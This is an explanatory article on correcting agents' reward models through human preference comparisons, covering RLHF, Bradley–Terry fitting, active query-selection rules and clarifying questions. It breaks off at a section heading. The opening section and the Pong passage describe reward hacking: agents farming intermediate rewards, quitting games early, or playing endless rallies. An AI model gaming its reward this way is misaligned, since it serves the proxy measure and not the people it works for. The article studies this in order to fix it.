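# Correcting an AI agent's reward model by asking people to compare: what the answers reveal and what they cannot

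## What is a preference query, and what is it meant to correct?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. If the person who decides what earns reward leaves out something that matters, the agent learns to do what the reward measures instead of what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that gathered intermediate rewards and never reached the actual goal, and others that left a game early to escape negative rewards. These agents were doing well by the reward they were given, so more training on it would have strengthened their behaviour instead of correcting it.

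A preference query shows a person two or more behaviours and asks which is better. The answer is used to revise an estimate of the reward, and the agent then trains on the new estimate. Researchers call the wider approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known as a stage in the training of ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on RLHF that, for language models, AI models now supply these judgements by default, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a substantial advantage over competitors. The more recent studies he cites favour having people judge the hard cases and AI models judge most of the rest.

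### Policies, returns and reward models

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions: for each state the agent may find itself in, the policy gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is one recorded run of behaviour, as a sequence of states and actions. For a language model, one response counts as a trajectory. The return of a trajectory τ is its total reward:

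R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, unless γ = 1, in which case they count in full. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

It is hard to write down the r that people have in mind for a household robot or a car in busy traffic. A designer can instead write a proxy reward, a reward function that stands in for what people want and may be wrong. The agent uses a reward model, which is its estimate, learned or given, of how good each behaviour is. In the simplest case, the reward model is a copy of the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy reward but does badly at what people want.

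Preference queries are meant to correct faults in an agent's reward model. For example, a robot may brush past people because nothing in its reward model penalises doing so, and it will keep doing this however well it steers. If it bumps into people because its steering is clumsy, it needs practice, and asking people which of two collisions they prefer will not help it much.

### Demonstrations, ratings and stored comparisons

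A person can also demonstrate a task, and the agent either copies the behaviour or infers a reward function from it (inverse reinforcement learning). This requires someone who can perform the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the agent will struggle to do better than its teacher, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives as a core intuition that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. An agent can learn from both demonstrations and comparisons. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes one that first imitates expert play, then improves on it using a reward model trained on both.

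A numerical rating scores one behaviour on its own, say 4 out of 5. Ratings can express how much better one behaviour is than another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons may hide this intensity of preference, but also that annotators calibrate their ratings differently, so one person's 4 may be another person's 3. Some developers ask for a graded comparison, from "A much better" to "B much better". Even then, Lambert points out, developers have tended to reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

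In a preference query, the agent (or the algorithm that trains it) picks the pair to be compared, normally from the agent's own recent behaviour and partly based on what the reward model leaves uncertain. Lambert cites research in which comparisons between a model's own outputs proved particularly important for effective training. Many comparisons used in training are instead chosen without the agent's involvement. Public datasets, for example, hold people's verdicts on chatbot responses, often from quite different models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, leaves out even these verdicts. It takes its prompts from one such dataset and gets every reward from a ready-made open reward model, so nobody is asked about the new model's behaviour.

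### How an answer changes the reward model

To learn from an answer, the agent needs an assumption about how people answer. The usual one is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write A ≻ B for "the person prefers A to B". Then

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

or, put differently, the log odds of preferring A to B are β times the difference in their returns. The consistency parameter β sets how strongly a difference in return shows in a person's answers. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss and carries no information about the reward. At β = 1 the person picks the better behaviour 73% of the time if it leads by 1, 88% of the time if it leads by 2, and 98% of the time if it leads by 4. Only the difference matters: adding 10 to both returns changes no prediction. Many papers write the formula without β, which amounts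 to setting it to 1 and letting the reward model find its own scale. Real people depart from the formula, for instance by overlooking things, but most reward models start from it.

Fitting a reward model means adjusting it until the formula predicts the answers that people in fact gave. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this by minimising a cross-entropy loss over all the pairs with an answer:

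loss(r̂) = −Σ [ μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A) ]

The probabilities come from the current reward model r̂. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are one half, and a pair that the person could not judge is left out of the sum. An answer that the reward model gave a probability of 88% adds 0.13 to the loss, and one that it gave 27% adds 1.31, so most of the change in the model comes from answers to which it gave a low probability. Minimising this loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable.

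The person gives one verdict on a whole run and does not score the individual steps. The reward model has to assign a reward to each step so that the sums account for the verdicts. This is possible because similar steps appear in many runs.

The fitting takes its place in a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy and records trajectories.
2. The algorithm selects pairs of trajectories, or of shorter segments cut from them, and asks a person which is better.
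3. The algorithm refits the reward model to the answers.
4. The agent retrains its policy to earn a high return by the new reward model, and goes back to acting.

The loop has to repeat because a changed policy reaches situations that nobody has answered queries about yet. Repeating it also means that the reward for the same action can change from one day of training to the next. Christiano and colleagues preferred learning algorithms that tolerate such changes, and they ran the stages in parallel so that the agent did not have to wait for a person.

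### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can make a fast run that passes close to a person or a slow run that keeps clear. Its two hypotheses are that people care only about speed, and that they also care about how close the robot passes. For each hypothesis, the table gives the return of each run and the probability that a person would prefer the slow run, calculated from the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

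| Hypothesis | Return of the fast, close run | Return of the slow, clear run | Probability that the person prefers the slow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only speed counts | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Closeness counts too | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The robot initially gives the second hypothesis a probability of 20%. With that belief, the fast run has an expected return of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and the slow run has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. So the robot speeds past people, and it will keep doing so as long as its belief stays the same.

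Now it shows a person both runs, and the person prefers the slow one. By Bayes' rule the new probability of the second hypothesis is

(0.2 × 0.88) / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.27) ≈ 0.45.

If p is the probability of the second hypothesis, the fast run has an expected return of 2(1 − p) and the slow run 1 + p, so the slow run is better when p is above 1/3. One answer raises p from below 1/3 to 0.45. The expected return of the fast run drops to 1.10 and that of the slow run rises to 1.45, so the robot slows down.

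After the answer, the robot still assigns a 55% probability to only speed mattering. It correctly goes slowly anyway, because going fast would lose 2 if closeness matters, while going slowly would lose only 1 if it doesn't. An agent can therefore need much less evidence to act correctly than to be sure what people want.

How much one answer changes the belief depends on β. With β = 3, the same answer would raise the belief to 84%. With β below about 0.53, the belief would stay under one third and the robot would carry on as before, and with β = 0 the belief would not change. An answer can also mislead by chance. At β = 1, a person who minds closeness will still pick the fast run 12% of the time, and that answer would lower the belief to 4%. It would then take three answers in favour of the slow run to change the robot's behaviour.

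The example is easier for the robot because the true hypothesis is already on its list. If the robot had considered only speed, under different weights, it could not have learned about closeness from any verdict on these two runs.

### The experiments of 2017

Researchers trained agents from preferences between behaviours before they applied the method to chatbots. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who introduced it independently in 2011. The early experiments were small. Akrour's group worked with at most four degrees of freedom, or with small discrete problems, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used the method with deep neural networks on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games, where the reward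 model's only input from the game was the screen image.

The agent in these experiments never received the true reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, choosing the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". They took three to five seconds per answer on average. Since the clips usually began from different situations, the team told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had got there. Before judging an Atari game, contractors played it for five minutes. To keep the agent from learning the goal in other ways, the team blacked out the score on the Atari screen and let episodes of the robot tasks continue after the robot fell over, because ending them early would have hinted that falling was bad.

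On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers per task came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic answers, which a program computed from the true reward, except on a four-legged walker task called Ant, where human answers did clearly better. The contractors' instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this guided learning better than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

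Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed, though the agent made substantial progress on most of them. On the driving game Enduro, it beat the comparison agent trained on the true reward, because that agent rarely overtook another car by random exploration, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, it failed to get past the first level, and the team suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge. All the curves for human feedback come from single runs, so small gaps between them and the other curves mean little.

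For correcting a reward nobody can write down, the more important trials tested behaviours that had no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 answers in under an hour. A two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800 answers, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave these answers themselves, so the results show what a person with a clear idea of the goal can teach, which may be more than a contractor could.

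These agents started with an untrained reward model, whereas the delivery robot started with a mistaken one, but the procedure for learning from an answer is the same. The reward model also went wrong in the experiments when the team collected all the answers at the beginning of training. It captured only part of the true reward, and the agent optimised that part. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

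They also tested comparisons against numerical scores by fitting the reward model to each clip's true score instead. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where reward sizes varied widely. On Atari, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. The test didn't measure how well people give scores, since a program supplied them, but the team had found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

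Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the difference in return grows, but people still make mistakes when the difference is large. The team adjusted for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. With the same adjustment, the delivery robot's belief would have moved to 42% instead of 45%, still enough to change what it does.

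To choose its questions, the algorithm trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it meant to show, and had each model predict which clip the person would prefer. It then showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most, because an answer will probably add little information where the models already agree. The results were mixed, and on some tasks the agent did worse than with pairs picked at random. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation. They wrote that the agent would ideally choose a question by the expected value of the information in its answer, and they left that to future work.

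## Which pair of behaviours should the agent show next?

A comparison of two runs has two possible answers, so it gives the agent at most one bit of information (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, *APReL*, 2021), as much as a person gets from seeing how a fair coin landed. Many comparisons give far less, either because the agent could have predicted the answer or because the person was more or less guessing. Active learning tries to choose questions whose answers will give the agent more information.

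Nearly all the rules for choosing pairs plan only one question at a time. The agent scores many candidate pairs, shows the person the highest-scoring one, updates its belief from the answer and scores the pairs again. Planning a whole sequence of questions would be better in principle, but the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves large cases quickly.

Most of the rules come from robotics, where researchers usually assume that the return of a run is a weighted sum of features:

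R(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + …

A programmer chooses the features φ, such as average speed or distance from the nearest person, and the agent has to learn the weights w. It keeps a probability for each candidate set of weights, as the delivery robot did for its two hypotheses.

### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed showing the pair whose answer will rule out the most candidate rewards, whichever way it falls. An answer seldom rules a candidate out completely. It multiplies the candidate's probability by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer. The products add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If the agent gave an answer the overall probability P, the answer removes 1 − P. The volume that a pair of runs A and B can be expected to remove is therefore

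P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(B)(1 − P(B)) = 2 P(A) P(B),

which is largest when the agent thinks both answers equally likely. In a driving simulation, this rule found the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions, or did not construct new runs to ask about.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault in the formula. If the agent shows a person the same run twice, each answer has a probability of one half, whatever the person cares about. The expected volume removed is therefore also one half, which is the highest score any pair can get. But the answer teaches the agent nothing, because it halves the probability of every candidate, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 restores the agent's previous belief.

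Volume removal works in practice because the search for the best pair usually stops at one that is only better than similar pairs, without reaching the useless optimum. Even so, the pairs it finds can be very hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate and starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal makes it ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. This question splits the candidate speeds in half, but the person can't see the difference.

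### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the pair with the highest information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a question with two answers, of probability p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the reward, because people don't always answer consistently. The difference is the uncertainty about the answer that comes from not knowing the reward, and it equals the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the reward.

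The delivery robot assigns a probability of 20% to its closeness hypothesis. The predicted probability that the person prefers the slow run is therefore 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.39, and the entropy of that answer is 0.97 bits. The entropy would be 0.84 bits if it were certain that only speed counted, and 0.53 bits if it were certain that closeness counted too. The weighted average of these two is 0.78 bits, so the question has an information gain of 0.97 − 0.78 = 0.19 bits. For two identical runs, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

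The table adds a third pair, in which the robot exaggerates the difference between the runs so much that either kind of person would be almost certain of the answer.

| Pair shown | Expected volume removed | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the reward were known (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical runs | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The fast run and the slow run | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
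| An exaggerated pair | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

Volume removal and information gain rank the three pairs in opposite orders. Volume removal ranks the exaggerated pair last because the robot, which is 80% sure that only speed counts, can already predict the answer fairly well. Information gain ranks it first because the answer would settle whether only speed counts. That pair is also the easiest of the three for a person to answer. Information gain favours easy questions without an extra term to reward them, because its second term lowers the score of questions that would make the person hesitate.

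Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching for something with a robot arm. They drew 100 reward functions at random and had a program answer the questions according to the Bradley–Terry model. Information gain learned the weights faster on all four tasks, even when the program could answer "about equal", an option that stops identical runs from getting the top score under volume removal. The program also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain than under volume removal, especially to the early questions, but only slightly fewer than it gave to random questions.

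Fifteen people then answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. People rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour that came from the reward learned by information gain. The groups were small. The studies also compared information gain only with volume removal, so they don't show how much it would help people compared with random questions.

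A question can also be too easy. Suppose the robot knows that people dislike close passes and needs to learn only how strongly. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the precision that one answer adds to its estimate (the Fisher information) is proportional to d² p(1 − p), where d is the difference in return between two runs that differ only in closeness, and p is the probability that the person picks the better one. The information is zero when the returns are equal, peaks at a difference of about 2.4, where the person picks the better run 92% of the time, and then falls as the answer becomes more predictable. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply Fisher information to the last layer of a language model's reward model and also recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward.

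*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues instead for near-ties, because the most ambiguous pairs are the most informative. This has some merit when several weights are unknown. Two runs may have almost the same return although one is much faster and the other keeps much further away, and the person's choice between them shows how they trade speed against distance. A pair is uninformative only if it is a tie under every candidate reward. Still, the answer to any single near-tie is close to random, so an agent that asks about them needs to ask more often.

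### Learning only what changes behaviour

Before the delivery robot asks a question, its uncertainty about the reward is 0.72 bits. If the person prefers the fast run, this drops to 0.24 bits. If the person prefers the slow run, it rises to 0.99 bits, because the robot's belief moves from 20% to 45%, which is closer to an even split. So the answer that corrects the robot's behaviour also makes it less sure about the reward. Information gain, averaged over both answers, is still positive, but it measures knowledge of the reward, while people want better behaviour from the robot.

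A question can teach the robot more about people's preferences without changing how it should behave. Suppose the robot had two versions of the closeness hypothesis, one in which people mildly dislike close passes and one in which they hate them, and the slow run was best under both. Finding out which is true could take many questions and would not change what the robot does here. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object to information gain because it treats every weight as equally worth knowing, even one that matters to only a few trajectories.

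Earlier, in 2020, Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed choosing two candidate rewards that are both likely and where mistaking one for the other would lose a lot of reward, then showing the person the best trajectory under each. For the delivery robot, those trajectories are the fast run and the slow run. The two possible mistakes would lower the robot's reward by 2 and 1, so the pair scores 0.8 × 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.48. According to Ellis and colleagues, this rule finds the best trajectory faster than information gain does, but it requires a planner that can find the best trajectory for any candidate reward, which is the hardest part of many tasks.

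Ellis and colleagues let the designer define what it means for two rewards to agree. The agent then asks the question after which two candidates drawn from its belief will, on average, agree most:

score(Q) = Σ E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)]

The sum runs over the possible answers q, and f(w, w′) measures how well candidates w and w′ agree. The two probabilities in the numerator give most weight to pairs of candidates that both predicted the answer. All the averages are over the agent's current belief, so the agent has to draw its sample of candidates only once per question.

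Suppose f is 1 when two candidates recommend the same run and 0 otherwise. Two candidates drawn from the delivery robot's initial belief agree 68% of the time. Asking about the fast and slow runs would raise this to 76% on average. Asking about identical runs would not raise it, and neither would a question that separated only the mild and severe versions of the closeness hypothesis.

Ellis and colleagues tried measuring the agreement between two rewards by whether they predict the same answers, whether they rank trajectories alike, and how far apart they are after removing differences that never affect the best policy. They tested these measures in cases where the agent learns in one setting and acts in another. In one test, the agent asked about a feeding robot with one make of arm and had to apply the reward to another make. In a second, it learned a standard of good writing from comments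 on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. A third used artificial data with 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently in the new setting. The new rule beat information gain in all three tests, by up to 85% according to the paper.

A program gave all the answers, though, and it was set so that about 95% of them agreed with the true reward. The rule also depends on where the designer expects the agent to be used. A difference between two rewards may have no effect on the trajectories the designer considered but matter a great deal on others.

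### Disagreement among reward models

The last two rules both score a pair by averaging over the agent's belief about the weights, which is manageable for a few dozen weights but very hard for a neural network with billions. Ellis and colleagues left the extension to such networks for future work. Researchers usually train several reward models instead and treat the spread of their predictions as the agent's uncertainty, as Christiano and colleagues did with three.

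Disagreement avoids the fault of volume removal. If the agent shows the same run twice, every reward model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either one, so the predictions have no variance. If the delivery robot's two hypotheses were reward models, weighted by their probabilities, the variance of their predictions would be 0 for the identical runs, 0.06 for the fast and slow runs and 0.16 for the exaggerated pair. Information gain ranks the three pairs in the same order.

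*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how disagreement was used to train a language model with nine billion parameters. The reward model has one large shared network and 100 small ones on top of it, each of which estimates the reward separately. The small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters. For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen responses, and the algorithm selects for comparison the two on which the 100 predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

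With fewer than 20,000 answers, the model matched one trained in the traditional way on 200,000. Only part of that tenfold saving comes from choosing the questions. The traditional method collected all its answers about the original model's responses, while the new one asked about the current model's responses and updated both that model and the reward model after every 64 answers. When Asghari and colleagues ran the new method with randomly chosen pairs, it still did much better than the traditional one, and choosing pairs by disagreement improved it further. Extrapolating from their curves, they project a thousandfold saving at a million answers.

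The answers came from a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. The team used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert that model's scores into choices. Real people would not follow the formula so exactly, and other kinds of error in their answers could do more harm when a rule chooses pairs for how informative the answers should be.

### Does choosing beat asking at random?

Other tests on language models have found little or no advantage in choosing pairs actively rather than at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Both the random and the active version compared responses from the current model and had the same number of answers to learn from. AI models gave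 the answers and judged the results. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those it gave before this training, averaged over three runs.

| Goal | Model trained | Judge | Random pairs | Actively chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork reward model | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
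| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver reward model | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork reward model | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random choice had a higher average than active choice in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of goal, model and judge, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Active choice took 20 times as long per round of questions and training, at 181 seconds compared with 9.

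Active choice helped most clearly in training runs that were prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from a weak reward model, it lost about 12 points of accuracy on general benchmarks with random choice, with enormous variation between runs, and 0.4 points with active choice. Most of this advantage disappeared with stronger models or better judges. Oh and colleagues suspect that the current model's responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn from a random pair, and that a model with so much prior training needs only light steering.

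However, Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which differs from both information gain and disagreement. It first picks the prompts on which the language model is least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses that the model already rates furthest apart. The second step may well select pairs whose answer the model could have predicted. They modelled the rule on one by Muldrew and colleagues, which *ActiveDPO* (2025) also tested and found to work well on a Gemma model but worse than random choice on Llama-2. So the negative result is evidence against this way of choosing more than against active choice in general. *ActiveDPO* also argues that the extra computing time matters little when people give the answers, because good human judgements usually cost far more. But this applies only if the rule reduces the number of answers needed, and in most of the combinations that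 Oh and colleagues tried it did not.

Choosing pairs by disagreement has also done poorly with human answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports tests of its proposed active method on 12 simulated control tasks, first with a program that answered by comparing true rewards. The method matched or beat other algorithms on most tasks, but it failed so badly on two that its average was poor compared with random choice. The researchers then repeated the tests with answers from a crowd of people. None of the methods predicted those answers well, and no active version beat its random counterpart. This may be partly because the method assumes a single person with one set of preferences.

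The evidence for active choice is thus strongest when the reward has at most a few dozen weights, or when the answers come from a program that responds exactly as the agent assumes people will. A team that collects human answers for a large model should test random choice in its own trials before adopting a more elaborate method.

### Candidates missing from the agent's list

All these rules rely on the agent's own list of candidate rewards. Suppose the delivery robot's candidates differ only in how much people value speed, and consider two equally fast runs, one of which passes close to a person. Every candidate predicts that people are equally likely to choose either run, so the pair has no information gain and produces no disagreement between candidates. A robot using either of those measures will never ask about this pair, although the answer could reveal that its candidates leave out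 distance from people. Volume removal would give the pair its top score, through the same fault that makes it favour identical runs, but the answer would not change the robot's belief.

Choosing pairs at random would at least produce such a pair occasionally. If people then repeatedly chose the clear run where the robot had predicted that both choices were equally likely, anyone who checked the record could tell that something was missing. This is a reason to keep some random questions even where an active rule learns faster.

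One reply to the objection is to make the list longer. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum. A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to a very wide range of functions, including ones with curves and thresholds, and the agent can still calculate which questions would be informative. This helps if people dislike a robot only once it comes within a metre of them. But if the robot doesn't record distance, no function of what it records will capture that dislike.

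A neural network that reads raw images or text has fewer such gaps, because nobody has to name the features in advance. But reward models trained on the same answers can all miss the same things and give similar wrong estimates. Asghari and colleagues add a second network, with fixed random weights, to each of their 100 small networks, which helps keep the estimates different on responses unlike any that people have judged. All 100 still build on one shared network, so they will probably all miss any quality it does not represent.

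The rules also depend on a model of the person. Under information gain, a question is easy if the assumed formula predicts a confident answer, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as that formula. They suggest learning a separate model of how each person answers. This would help the agent judge which questions a person can answer, but it would not expand the list of things the person might care about. To expand it, the agent needs outside help, such as someone who names a feature to ask about, or a reference policy whose behaviour differs from the agent's in ways that none of the agent's candidates would have suggested.

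## What do targeted questions add to plain comparisons?

When a person prefers the delivery robot's slow run, the robot learns which run was better but not why. The slow run kept further from people, but it was probably quieter as well. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses that both give speed a weight of 1. The first gives distance from people a weight of 2 and quietness a weight of 0, and the second swaps those two weights. If the two runs differ by 1 on each feature, both hypotheses predict that the person will choose the slow run 73% of the time. The robot therefore can't learn which hypothesis is right from this comparison, however often it asks about this pair.

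With a targeted question, the robot can ask directly why a person prefers one run to another. With plain comparisons, it could look for a quiet run that passes close to people and a noisy one that keeps clear. Such pairs can be hard to find if, say, fast motors are always noisy, and with many features the robot would need many of them.

### Asking which feature decided the choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a second question to each comparison: which feature was most responsible for your preference? They assume that people tend to name a feature that matters to them and also differs a lot between the two runs:

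P(f) = exp(β w_f |φ_f(A) − φ_f(B)|) / Σ exp(β w_i |φ_i(A) − φ_i(B)|)

w_f is the weight of feature f, and the sum runs over all the features. With β = 1, the person would name distance 67% of the time under the delivery robot's first hypothesis and 9% of the time under its second. If the robot starts with both hypotheses equally likely, the answer "distance" raises the probability of the first to 88%. The answer "speed" changes nothing, because speed has the same weight under both.

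In driving simulations with seven features, the combined questions identified the true weights faster than comparisons alone, even when the simulated answers contained mistakes. In a small pilot, people also did better on the comparison itself, with an estimated consistency parameter of 5.65 when the feature question was included and 1.6 when it wasn't. At those values, people who would spot a given difference in return 60% of the time in a plain comparison would spot it 81% of the time in a combined one. Some of this improvement may have come from the choice of pairs, because the algorithm for combined questions selected runs that differed in only a few features.

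In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask a person choosing between two mushrooms to also compare their colours, sizes and other features one at a time, then describe in words which features mattered. The method treats any feature the person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice, so it can swap that feature's values between the two mushrooms and assume the preference would stay the same. If each mushroom has six features and the person mentions only one, a single answer yields up to 31 extra comparisons for training.

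With simulated answers, this method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was greatest when few features mattered. Answers from 36 people gave similar results, but the researchers had assigned these people a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it. People who compared every feature took longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and found it harder to describe their preferences. People who also described the important features in words reported no such difficulty. Each group had only 12 people, so this is weak evidence that describing the features took no extra effort.

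People may also leave out a feature for reasons other than indifference. If both of the delivery robot's runs keep well clear of pedestrians, a person will explain their choice by speed and have no reason to mention distance. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so a feature that is the same in both options stays unchanged. The method would still go wrong if the person forgot to mention a feature that did differ. It also assumes that a reward is a sum of separate feature rewards, which fails for someone who likes footballs more than basketballs but has no opinion on size or bounce.

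### Questions in ordinary language

A feature question usually covers only features already on the agent's list. An open question, such as "What bothered you about that run?", can lead someone to mention noise even if the designer never thought of it.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented cases for the person to judge. It then predicted the person's verdicts on new cases. Other participants instead wrote a short description of their preferences or labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants in total.

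GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than written descriptions did in 6 of the 10 settings reported, or in 7 if the measure also counted how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on all three subjects, though the difference was not statistically significant for the moral one. People generally found answering these questions or judging cases less mentally demanding than writing a description.

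Asking people for reasons assumes that they know them. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, predictions based on the written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. A comparison would have revealed this participant's mistake, because they would have judged specific addresses instead of stating a rule.

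*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) combines a description with comparisons. A person first describes the route they want, such as a safe and scenic one, and a language model turns the description into weights on ten concepts. Comparisons between routes then refine the weights, and the person can add an explanation to any answer. In a second test, on household tasks, the learned reward predicted 92% of unseen preferences after five answers, compared with 82% when learned from comparisons alone. The description had already established most of the concepts' relative importance. In route planning, the comparison-only method began to catch up with more answers.

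A language model also helps to choose the pairs. The algorithm first ranks pairs by how close to a coin toss the answer would be under each candidate reward, averaged over the candidates. Two identical routes would rank first, so this method has the same fault as volume removal. In these tests, a program stood in for the person and could not answer if the routes were too similar on the concepts to which it gave the most weight. It could answer about 64% of all route pairs but only 43% of those selected by the ranking. When a language model used comments on earlier questions to screen the top-ranked pairs for ones that a person could answer, the share rose to 58%, still below the share for random pairs. The screening made the learned reward more accurate in route planning. Mahmud and colleagues leave studies with real users to future work.

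Language-model agents that write code or research a topic can also ask what a user meant. The answer usually guides the current task rather than revising a stored reward model, but the agent still has to find a useful question. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes three common failures. The most common when the agent has only one turn is to assume a meaning and carry on, such as taking "clean up" to mean deleting records with missing values. The agent may also ask something too general to help, such as "Can you provide more details?", or invent a condition, such as that the data is already sorted.

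Newer designs give the agent stricter instructions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a separate model decides whether to ask, and it may not ask for anything the agent's tools could look up. The agent in *IntentRL* (2026) has to find the most important piece of missing information and offer two or three possible answers.

Researchers often test such agents on simulated users. The simulated user in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) answers from a hidden, unambiguous version of the question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tells its simulated user that it knows exactly what it meant. These tests can measure whether an agent recovers a settled intention, but they leave out people like the one who was mistaken about their own rule for email addresses.

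### Finding the feature to ask about

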